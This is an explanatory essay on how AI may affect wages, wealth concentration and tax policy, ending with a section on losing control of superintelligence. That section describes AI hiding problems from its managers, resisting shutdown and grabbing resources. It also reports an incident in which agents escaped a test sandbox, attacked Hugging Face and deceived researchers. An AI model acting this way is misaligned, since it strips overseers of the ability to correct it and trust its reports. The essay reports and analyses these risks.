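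The argument holds only if nothing besides human skill and computing power is scarce. Workers would also need land, buildings and energy for their zone, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo concedes this but replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it didn't, wages and income from land together would still rise, though that would do little for people who rent their homes. His guarantee also covers only the total, so a group of workers would see their pay drop at once if AI suddenly mastered the last task that kept them scarce.

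Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can collapse. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, work consists of many small tasks, and machines first take over those that require the least computation. At first this raises wages, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, displaced workers crowd into the few tasks left, and wages fall. In one example, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, wages climb until machines do about 80 percent of the tasks and then drop by about 85 percent.

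Investment pushes the other way, since additional machines make people scarcer by comparison. Korinek and Suh simulate this race in four scenarios:

- Machines take on 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output and wages both keep rising, with output growing by about 2 percent a year.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise a little and then collapse, while economic growth reaches 18 percent a year.
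- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- Machines take on a large share of tasks quickly, but some tasks remain very hard to automate. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year.

The most important assumption is about whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. If there is, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh think there might be a limit because the human brain has finite computing capacity. Wages could still keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

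A limited supply of a resource such as minerals makes workers worse off because it holds back investment in new machines. When Korinek and Suh assume in their first scenario that such a resource earns 10 percent of national income, wages peak after about ten years and later collapse, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

These results are closer to Restrepo's than they look, because in both models wages cannot fall below those of an economy with no automation. Wages can fall far in Korinek and Suh's model because it starts from a modern economy, where machines already make workers more productive. With their starting values, the wage ends up at just over a third of its original level.

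Wages can collapse without making anyone poor. Korinek and Suh assume a single typical household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so it gains more as an owner than it loses as a worker. Their model would lead to Hinton's forecast only if ownership were very unequal.

### Why the gap might keep growing

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel begin with the unequal ownership of wealth. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

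They argue that in the past, as the rich invested in more tools, there eventually weren't enough workers to use them, so returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would not lose value in this way, so nearly all income would come from owning capital. The poorest half of American households own only about 1 percent of publicly traded shares, and their main asset is often a house, which contributes nothing to making robots.

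The gap would then keep widening, because some investments are open only to the rich. Small investors, for instance, could not buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market until the company was worth more than a trillion dollars. Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. Their claim is about shares of wealth, and they allow that wages could still be very high.

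The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that owners' share of income can rise without reaching 100 percent, which is an extreme case. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in everything, the share can reach 100 percent only if capital grows without limit, and capital wears out. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a return of 3 percent, each new machine must earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with owners receiving 70 or 80 percent of income.

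Albrecht's objection weakens Trammell and Patel's conclusion more than it weakens Hinton's. If the labour share fell from 60 to 20 percent, the economy would have to triple in size to keep total pay from falling. With slow growth, workers would be worse off even if owners took far less than all income.

A falling labour share does not always mean lower pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation in the United States would reduce the labour share further but still raise average wages. Some industries might pay less, and inequality would probably grow because so few people own much capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that a rise in inequality might be temporary. In its scenarios, inequality returns towards its old level if AI remains a tool or automates only some essential tasks, and stays high only if AI no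 longer needs human labour to complement it.

Albrecht also attacks the proposed tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will invest less when taxed, and workers with fewer machines will earn less. This is a serious problem while most people live on wages, but it matters much less once wages are a tiny part of income, because the government can pay people directly from the tax revenue.

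### The "permanent underclass" and the critique from the left

In Silicon Valley, people who fear this future talk about a "permanent underclass". They worry that anyone who does not own much capital before AI takes over most work will never be able to acquire it, because wages will be too low to save from. Trammell and Patel advise readers who want a share of the future to accumulate capital early, join or found private AI companies, and take unusually large risks. They admit that most people who take such risks will go bust, but say that taking them is the only hope of catching up.

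Not everyone can escape by buying shares. If millions of people try to buy the same shares, the price goes up, and the existing owners gain most. No one knows which shares to buy, either. Korinek and Suh think that computing power may earn very high returns for a time and then become an ordinary investment. Anish Acharya has doubts about the whole fear, partly because so many companies still compete in AI.

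The phrase also mixes up being poor with being unable to rise. People at the bottom of a very rich society might live better than today's millionaires and still have no chance of joining the owners. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would happily accept living for centuries with a thousand times his present wealth, even if somebody else owned a galaxy. He reports that Patel thinks such inequality is hard to justify even if everyone else has an income of $10 million a year. Mowshowitz worries more that enough wealth can buy political power. He also doubts that people would remain the owners once AI systems managed all the investments.

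Garry Tan of Y Combinator replied to Trammell and Patel that open markets work far better than redistribution. Mowshowitz called this a terrible response, because people with no wages or capital would starve no matter how far prices fell. He thinks a very small tax could prevent this in such a rich world, as long as someone could still enforce it.

Critics on the political left object to private ownership itself. In their view, a basic income would leave the same few people owning the machines, and those owners could later campaign to cut the income. Hinton's remark about the capitalist system suggests a similar objection, although he did not propose another system. Piketty proposes a steep, worldwide tax on capital. Trammell and Patel support it partly because it would spread ownership, and they add that if spreading ownership did not matter, "we might as well go fully communist" and let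 the state own everything. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns.

Public ownership would address the fear that owners will stop paying, but it would give great power to whoever runs the state. It also would not address Hinton's point about dignity, because a citizen who owned an equal share of every data centre would have a right to the income but would still not be needed to run them.

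Some economists argue that companies could choose different technology. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have warned about "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. Governments could discourage it and favour tools that help people do more. Trammell and Patel think this cannot work in the long run. They argue that if wages keep rising, it will eventually become profitable to build machines that replace people completely.

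### Can profits soar if few people can buy?

The Citrini scenario also challenges Hinton's forecast of soaring profits, because in it companies run short of customers. As Fortune (2026) describes it, profits reach a record before mass layoffs hollow out the American consumer base. Citrini called the result "Ghost GDP", output that benefits the owners of computing power but never reaches ordinary consumers.

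*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why companies might keep replacing workers even if they can foresee the consequences. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do the job for $30, so replacing her saves the company $70 a day. She makes up 30 percent of her lost pay from other sources, which leaves her with $70 a day less than before. She would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 a day in sales.

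If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that replaced her loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm keeps automating until fitting AI into the next job costs $66.50 of the saving, but their combined profit would be highest if they stopped at $35. With a very large number of firms, they automate twice as much as would be best for them. On these figures, their owners then make no more profit than before they started, provided that some jobs remain too awkward to automate.

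So Hinton may be wrong that profits will soar, but workers would still lose their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income would raise living standards without changing the firms' incentive to automate, and that only a tax on automation would fully correct that incentive. Their basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, but they report that the problem persists when they relax this assumption.

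The effect on the economy as a whole depends heavily on what owners do with their money. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*, by hybridhorizons, cites the economist Guy Berger's point that the wages companies save become profits, lower prices, investment or taxes. If an economy produces 100 units a year, all belonging to a few owners, they could consume 30 and spend 70 on new robots, power stations and data centres, and no goods would go unsold. A supermarket chain would go bankrupt in such an economy, but a maker of robots would prosper. Edhan and Hellman's breakaway is a version of this in which the machines' income pays for more machines.

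A sudden wave of layoffs could still cause a crash like the one Citrini describes. Unemployed people cut their spending at once, while new power stations take years to build, and families who default on their mortgages can bring down banks. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect trouble along the way, but it doesn't show that owners will need ordinary customers once they have other things to buy.

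### Would competition pass the gains on?

Competition between AI companies is a better reason to doubt that their shareholders will get most of the gains. If several companies sell equally good models, each must cut its price until it barely covers the cost of computing. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology have rarely kept most of the profits from it. The gains from railways went mainly to people who traded the goods they carried, and less to railway owners and engineers.

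That helps people as customers. If rival insurers used the same AI, the insurer from the earlier example would have to share its savings through lower premiums. But cheaper AI also reduces the most the claims handler can earn. If competition cuts the cost of having AI do her job from $15 an hour to $5, she can expect no more than $5 from any insurer. As with Andreessen's goods for pennies, she gains overall only if prices fall faster than her pay.

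In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage eventually stops falling. Computing power always has some other valuable use, so its price in real goods levels off, and her wage levels off with it. She might then live better than she does now if AI had made food, energy and housing plentiful. If land or minerals remained scarce, competition between AI companies would pass much of the gain to the owners of those resources.

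## AI company heads who predict both abundance and upheaval

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expect the gains that Khosla predicts, but they also share Hinton's fear of the outcome. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) wrote that AI would shift even more power from labour to capital, and that unless public policy adapted, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". He ended the same essay by saying that the future could be "almost unimaginably great". Amodei has predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs in one to five years, and also that it could compress a century of progress into a decade. Neither man sees a contradiction, because both think politics will decide which of these futures most people get. Their position is still awkward because their own companies are helping to cause the upheaval.

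### Altman's plan to collect tax in shares

Altman predicted in 2021 that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, which they now do. He expected them to do assembly-line work in the next decade and almost everything in the decades after that. He expected goods to get cheaper as machines replaced paid labour, and asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, a $300,000 house would cost about $300 after twenty years. He described robots building the house with solar power and local materials on land you already own. But many people own no land, and Altman expected land to rise in value because its supply is fixed.

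Altman therefore proposed the American Equity Fund, a public wealth fund financed by taxes on companies and land. Every year, large companies would give the fund new shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of their land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute both to every citizen over 18. Altman estimated that American companies were worth about $50 trillion and privately held land $30 trillion. He assumed that both values would double in ten years and that the tax would reduce them by 15 percent, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

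Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them abroad, and because citizens who own shares want companies to do well. He would bar people from selling future payments or borrowing against them, but they could still sell the shares they already had, and people short of money probably would. Even so, the plan would address much of the concern raised by Trammell and Patel, who fear that almost everything will end up belonging to whoever is richest when full automation arrives. A company that issued 2.5 percent more shares every year would have given citizens about 22 percent of its stock after ten years and half after 28. To protect investment, Altman wanted the constitution to limit the tax, and the full rate to apply only after the economy had grown by 50 percent.

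Altman's next major essay on the subject, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), mentions no fund and no tax. He admitted that "whole classes of jobs" would go away, but he expected the world to get rich so fast that it could seriously consider policies it never could before. He recommended first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people really want, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

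Access to AI is worth much less to a worker than ownership of it. If the claims handler from the earlier example gets a free superintelligence, she can start a business with it, but so can every other claims handler, and the insurer has the same system. She gains as a customer, but she can earn a living only from something that AI doesn't supply. OpenAI sells access, so this kind of sharing costs the company the least.

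### Shorter weeks and a stake for every citizen

OpenAI returned to taxes on 6 April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper it called "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Angelo's *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (2026), OpenAI suggested higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest, and perhaps new taxes on lasting profits from AI and on automated labour. The taxes are meant to protect public revenue, much of which comes from wages and would shrink if wages fell. OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies would supply part of the starting money and that the fund would pay its returns to citizens as dividends.

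The proposal for a four-day week would start with trials of 32 hours at full pay. Suppose AI lets each of an office's 100 workers finish 40 hours of work in 32. The office could produce as much as before, pay the same wages and give everyone an extra day off. But the employer could instead dismiss 20 workers, keep the rest on 40 hours and save a fifth of the payroll. An employer under pressure from cheaper rivals will be tempted to do that, so the shorter week would probably need a law, a subsidy or a strong union. A shorter week also wouldn't help someone whose whole job AI can do.

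Altman used to be the technology industry's best-known supporter of a universal basic income, and he helped fund an experiment with cash payments. TechSpot reported that he later floated "universal basic compute", a share of computing power for each person. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* describes an interview on 30 April 2026 in which he said he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as he once had. He now wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

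This is a smaller change than it sounds, since his 2021 plan already paid people partly in shares. Ownership has an advantage over a fixed payment. If AI triples the profits of the companies in the fund, citizens' dividends can triple too, whereas a payment of $1,000 a month stays at $1,000 until politicians raise it. Shares in AI companies would also tend to gain value in the future where AI replaces the most workers, so they would work a little like insurance against job loss. But in a crash like the one Citrini imagined, people could lose their jobs and their dividends together.

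Computing power is harder to live on. People could pay rent with their monthly allotment only by selling it, and their income would then rise and fall with the price of computing. Weeks objects that such private schemes could replace citizenship with dependence on companies, and wants legislation and progressive taxes instead.

### How big a stake?

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the top AI companies, paid in stock. People in the industry had talked about 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and President Trump said that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing". Altman met Sanders to discuss the idea. By July, OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5 percent stake and hoped other AI companies would do the same, but Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described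 the talks as very preliminary.

The payout depends on the size of the stake. Senator Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend from his fund would pay everyone in America a little over $1,000 a year. A 5 percent stake in the same companies would be a tenth as large and pay about $100 a year. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have collected about that stake in two years and kept collecting. The Fulcrum criticises the 5 percent plan on similar grounds, as a single injection of money, whereas countries like Norway have funds that replenish themselves.

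A public stake also gives the government a conflict of interest. If it owned part of OpenAI, it would lose money by blocking the release of a dangerous OpenAI model. Fortune (2026) raises practical questions, such as who would choose the companies and what would happen if they proved uncompetitive. A fund that held shares in every large company, as Altman first proposed, would mostly avoid the problem of choosing.

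### Amodei's fear of a stuck economy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei explained that he talks about risks because he thinks they are the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future, though people sometimes take him for a doomer. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought it could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, but he did not expect it to transform the world overnight, because research would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. His favourite example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. It took them another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

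Amodei was fairly calm about jobs in his 2024 essay. He expected people to stay useful for a while because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain by dividing up work even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs a secretary, because an hour of surgery is worth far more than an hour of typing. In the long run, he thought AI would become so cheap and capable that comparative advantage would no longer protect people.

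By January 2026, Amodei had become much more worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if AI is thousands of times as productive as a person, even the small costs of dealing with people could make it pointless to hire them, and that anyone still hired might earn very little.

Amodei agrees with Andreessen that there is no fixed amount of work, and he cites farming as an example of how workers recovered from past automation. When machines did 90 percent of a farm job, the worker could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. When machines did nearly all of it, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat. He argues that AI is improving faster than people can retrain, and that it affects finance, consulting and law at the same time, so a graduate who can't get into one of them can't easily switch to another. He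 also expects AI to be good at the new jobs that growth creates, and says that when it has a weakness, developers often fix it within months.

Amodei also thinks AI is advancing from the bottom of the range of human ability to the top. It went from the level of a mediocre programmer to that of a very strong one, and he fears that it will replace less able people first in other office jobs too, leaving them in an "underclass" that retraining cannot help. The study of customer-support agents that Leigh cites found that AI helped the least skilled most. This may not contradict Amodei's fear, because an assistant that can bring a novice up to the average may soon be able to do the novice's job alone.

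In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei considers what governments should do. They usually have to weigh equality against growth, because high taxes can slow the economy. He compares this choice to a dial and worries that AI could leave it stuck on the "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He has suggested that growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. At 15 percent, an economy doubles in five years, so a government could afford to share a great deal.

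In the January essay, Amodei shares Hawking's fear that the rich would block taxes to share the wealth, even if sharing became very affordable, because ordinary people would lose their influence once the economy no longer needed them. But he also warns billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". These warnings conflict, since people without influence can't impose a tax. Both can be right only if voters keep their power for some years and lose it later.

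### Anthropic's plans for 5 percent unemployment, 10 percent and beyond

Anthropic published a plan for the United States alongside the June essay, recommending different policies for three levels of unemployment. Its stated aim is to buy time "month by month, and year by year" (Anthropic, 2026).

The first level is about 5 percent, slightly above the latest rate of 4.3 percent given in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). The government already opens investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend these accounts to young adults and to workers whose jobs AI threatens, and eventually to everyone of working age. It would also let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic admits that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon, since $5,000 growing at 7 percent a year takes ten years to become about $10,000.

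Another measure at this level is wage insurance. If the claims handler loses her $40-an-hour job and takes one at $28, the government would pay her part of the $12 difference for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that this gets more people back to work and pays for itself, but says studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It also suggests tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them.

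If unemployment reached about 10 percent, the level of a severe recession, Anthropic would have unemployment benefits last longer automatically, without waiting for Congress. People who had used up their benefits or failed to find a first job would get monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers, as long as the rules applied to every company.

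The third level is unemployment above any historical peak, which Gizmodo takes to mean more than 25 percent. At this level, the government would have to replace many people's wages for years. Benefits would gradually shift from amounts based on past earnings towards the same amount for everyone. Anthropic lists possible ways to pay for this, including higher capital gains taxes, taxes on consumption and charges on the use of AI. It also lists ways to share the money, including a basic income and public wealth funds, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

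New taxes would be necessary because governments tax work more heavily than capital. In the earlier imaginary country, AI raises pay from 60 to 80 and capital income from 40 to 120. If the government taxes pay at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, its revenue rises from 24 to 42, but falls from 24 to 21 percent of national income. It also has many more people to support.

The plan's biggest weakness is that its main trigger is unemployment. In the simulations by Korinek and Suh that Anthropic cites, everybody keeps working while wages collapse, so unemployment would never trigger the later measures. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and the labour share, but it doesn't say how far either must fall before they should act.

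Fast growth could also come without unemployment reaching the third level. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents its economists' model of the American economy. In the model's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent a year by 2030 and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. That is close to the combination of growth and unemployment Amodei describes, yet under Anthropic's plan it would call mainly for temporary help.

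### Will people find new work?

Altman and Amodei disagree most about jobs. Altman expects the change to feel "impressive but manageable" and thinks the 2030s may not be wildly different in the ways that matter most, such as family life. But he told the television host Jimmy Fallon in December 2025 that he worried about the "rate of change" (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*). Amodei grants that many companies will be slow to adopt AI, but he already allows for this in his forecast of one to five years for entry-level jobs. He suspects that AI will be able to do most or all jobs well before the five years are up.

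Altman is confident that people will find new things to do. He writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would say many of us have "fake jobs", and that the jobs of the far future may look just as fake to us. He thinks people have a lasting advantage over machines because we care about other people and not much about machines.

Amodei doubts that people's preference for dealing with humans will protect enough jobs. Many people say they find it easier to talk about their problems with an AI than with a therapist. When his sister had medical problems while pregnant, she thought Anthropic's model Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors, and it was also better at the diagnosis. One family's experience proves little, but it counts against the assumption that patients will always prefer a human.

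Chess is a better test of Altman's argument. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, and people still admire human champions, as Amodei points out. But very few people make a living from chess. The example gives good reason to expect that people will still have things they want to master, but little reason to think they will be paid for it. Amodei similarly says that people will need both an income and a purpose, and that policy can directly provide only the income.

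Altman's 2021 plan would have taxed every large company and every landowner, whether or not they used AI. Amodei suggests taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. The consumption taxes on Anthropic's list would fall on everyone, including the people the money is supposed to help. With a 10 percent sales tax, a basic income of $20,000 would buy only about $18,000 worth of goods.

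Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who later took charge of AI at Microsoft, hold similar views. Hassabis told The Guardian in 2025 that AI could bring change ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. He expects "radical abundance" and considers its fair distribution a political question. Suleyman argued in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that societies must contain AI and synthetic biology, even though history suggests that nobody can contain a useful technology for long. In early 2026 he predicted that AI would automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months, which is even faster than Amodei's forecast.

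### "Cover for regulatory nihilism"

Much of what these companies offer is voluntary. Amodei says AI companies can encourage customers to do more with the same staff instead of cutting jobs, though he concedes both will happen. He thinks rich companies might one day keep paying employees who no longer contribute anything. He also thinks wealthy people have a duty to give, and he and his co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth. But he says a problem this large will need government action.

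Critics of OpenAI's paper doubted that the company would help bring about such action. Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, said she had heard the same ideas there in 2023, but that "real mechanisms" to carry them out were missing. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He argued that changes this large will not happen by themselves, and that the industry should use its lobbying money to support them. So far some of that money has instead gone to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the group's biggest donor.

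OpenAI responds that technology companies should not make these choices alone. It presented the paper as the start of a public debate, and Altman argued in *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) that politicians make better decisions if they have time to discuss the issues first. In August the company gave 14 outside groups a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to develop such policy ideas, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Some critics praised the paper. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has accused OpenAI of intimidation, called it "a real improvement" on the company's earlier ones.

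Anthropic has promised more money, committing $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship programme. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which describes these commitments, also says that voluntary action is no substitute for government. The $350 million would replace one year's pay for 7,000 people who earn $50,000, so it can only help people prepare. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" of a future tax, but doesn't name an amount. It was more specific about safety, drafting a legislative proposal for compulsory testing of powerful models.

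It would be unfair to blame Altman or Amodei because Congress has not passed a tax law, but OpenAI and Anthropic could each give shares to a public fund without one. OpenAI's talks about a 5 percent stake come closest to a binding commitment, because the company could not easily take the shares back once it had handed them over.

### "Someone else would build it"

Some critics say that people should stop building a technology if they expect it to put millions out of work and perhaps escape human control. The company heads reply that others would build it anyway. Altman called the AI revolution "unstoppable" in 2021. Amodei wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if one company held back, others would develop the technology nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep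 developing it. Altman also says that a company at the frontier gains time to help others prepare. At the April event, he said that freely available models would soon be good at finding security holes, so people who defend software need the strongest models first.

This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone. If five companies are building similar systems and one quits, workers keep their jobs a little longer at most, and the world loses whatever extra care that company would have taken. But all five might prefer that none of them build the system and still go ahead, because each expects the others to. The firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* keep replacing workers for much the same reason. A rule that bound all five would solve this problem, so a company can't justify opposing such a rule by saying that others would build the system anyway. Anthropic accepts this about jobs and wants any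 limits on the pace of displacement to apply to all companies, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market".

Both men have since publicly supported a slower pace, and if coordination can achieve that, AI is not as unstoppable as they used to say. A rule that covered only American companies would not slow China, so Amodei wants democracies to deny it advanced chips.

The argument has also helped create the competitors it refers to. Fear of Google helped bring about OpenAI, and Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 with more emphasis on safety. Each new company may have been more careful than its rivals, but it also gave them another reason to hurry.

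Greater care also doesn't help much with unemployment. A careful company may build an AI that is less likely to deceive its users or help a terrorist, which is a good reason to prefer that company. But if the AI works well, an insurer can use it to replace the claims handler no matter who made it. She is better off with a careful builder than a careless one only if the careful one shares its profits or uses its influence to get governments to share them. If AI would have arrived at almost the same time without Altman and Amodei, they deserve little of the blame for the lost jobs or the credit for the cures.

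## AI surpassing humanity: extinction to most, progress to a few

A superintelligence might not stay under the control of the company that built it, however careful that company was. AI could then replace humans as the dominant form of intelligence, which people in this debate call succession. Most of them see it as a catastrophe and assume it would end in human extinction. A few scientists and technologists see it as the next stage in the history of life and think we should be proud of it. Some of the people who disagree most sharply about whether succession would be good make nearly the same forecast of what will happen.

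### How people could lose control

Hawking argued that a very capable AI would try to survive and acquire resources, whatever its goal. The full argument has more steps. Suppose a shipping company lets an AI run its whole business and tells it to cut delivery times.

1. Companies build AI that can pursue a goal for weeks without supervision, because customers will pay for it.
2. Nobody writes the AI's goals into it line by line. Developers reward behaviour they like during training, and the system may end up pursuing something that only resembles what they wanted. The shipping AI might have learned to lower the delivery times in the company's records.
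3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. The AI doesn't have to fear death. It only has to work out that it can't cut delivery times after a shutdown.
4. If the managers would correct the AI once they noticed the problem, it has a reason to hide the problem or to stop them. An AI much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking would probably succeed.
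5. People would then survive only as long as the AI's plans left room for them, and they could not try again with a better design.

Hinton gave a different example in an interview with The Atlantic, reported by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. If someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent one might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one, Hinton says, would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

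An AI can know what people meant without caring about it, just as a tax lawyer usually knows what a law was for and still looks for the loophole. Hinton says today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal they are given, rather than human well-being. He thinks even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from us "because that's the way to get stuff done".

For years the argument rested mostly on thought experiments and staged tests. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, instructed to work out how to exploit a software flaw, broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Ma, the agents also learned to work together and conspired to deceive the researchers about their actions. In September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, including some after it added safeguards.

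The attack is good evidence that AI agents will hide what they are doing when it helps them finish a task, and that a leading developer can fail to contain them. It is much weaker evidence for extinction, because the agents were pursuing an aggressive version of a goal that people had given them, and people found out. According to the extinction argument, nobody would find out in time if the agents were far more capable than the researchers, and an experiment with weaker agents can't test that.

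### From a 10 percent chance to near certainty

Hinton first put the chance of disaster at about 10 percent in 2023, the year he left Google. He raised the figure a year later, and now says there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Asked about this on the BBC's Newsnight, Hinton said that 10 percent seemed not unreasonable, that 1 percent would be silly, and that nobody really knows how to make such an estimate. He added that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). The shorter timescale makes the same 10 percent a higher yearly risk, about 1 percent a year if spread evenly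 over ten years, compared with about a quarter of a percent a year over 40.

According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Jensen Huang replied that Hinton's number was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

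Huang is right that Hinton did not calculate the figure from data. But no data show that the risk is close to zero, and Huang said in the same interview that AI labs should not release systems they can't control. Hinton's comparison is also flawed, because someone who skips a bus can take the next one, but a world that gave up AI would lose the medical treatments he expects from it. Hinton does not want to give up AI. Ma reports that Hinton wants regulation to work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, with independent evaluators testing the models. In October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body that would set containment standards for models that can hack and keep a record of failures.

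Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more certain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue that every person on Earth will die if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding.

Much of their confidence comes from the second step of the argument. They say that developers grow an AI rather than craft it, so nobody can look inside and check what its goals are. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and produced people who like calorie-free sweeteners. They expect a superintelligence to similarly end up with strange goals that had some connection with its training, very few of which would require living people. They admit they can't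 say how the AI would win, but someone playing chess against the best computer can't predict its moves either and can still predict the result.

The chess comparison supports the claim that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that there would be a conflict. That depends on how far an AI's goals would drift from what its developers wanted. Evolution had no foresight and could not inspect its results, whereas developers can test a model, read some of its internal workings and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these methods work on systems too weak to fool anyone, and that people will have only one chance with a system that is strong enough. If they are right, the outcome depends on whether methods developed on weak systems still work on strong ones. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is compatible with the methods working. Yudkowsky and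 Soares think they almost certainly won't, and want an international treaty that stops the race and puts all large collections of AI chips under supervision.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The one-sentence statement of 2023 had only called reducing the risk of extinction a priority. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the proposed prohibition is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

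Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and businessman Richard Branson. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists Emad Mostaque, founder of the AI company Stability AI, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of the heads of those four companies signed. The institute, which organised the statement, later counted 134,015 signatures.

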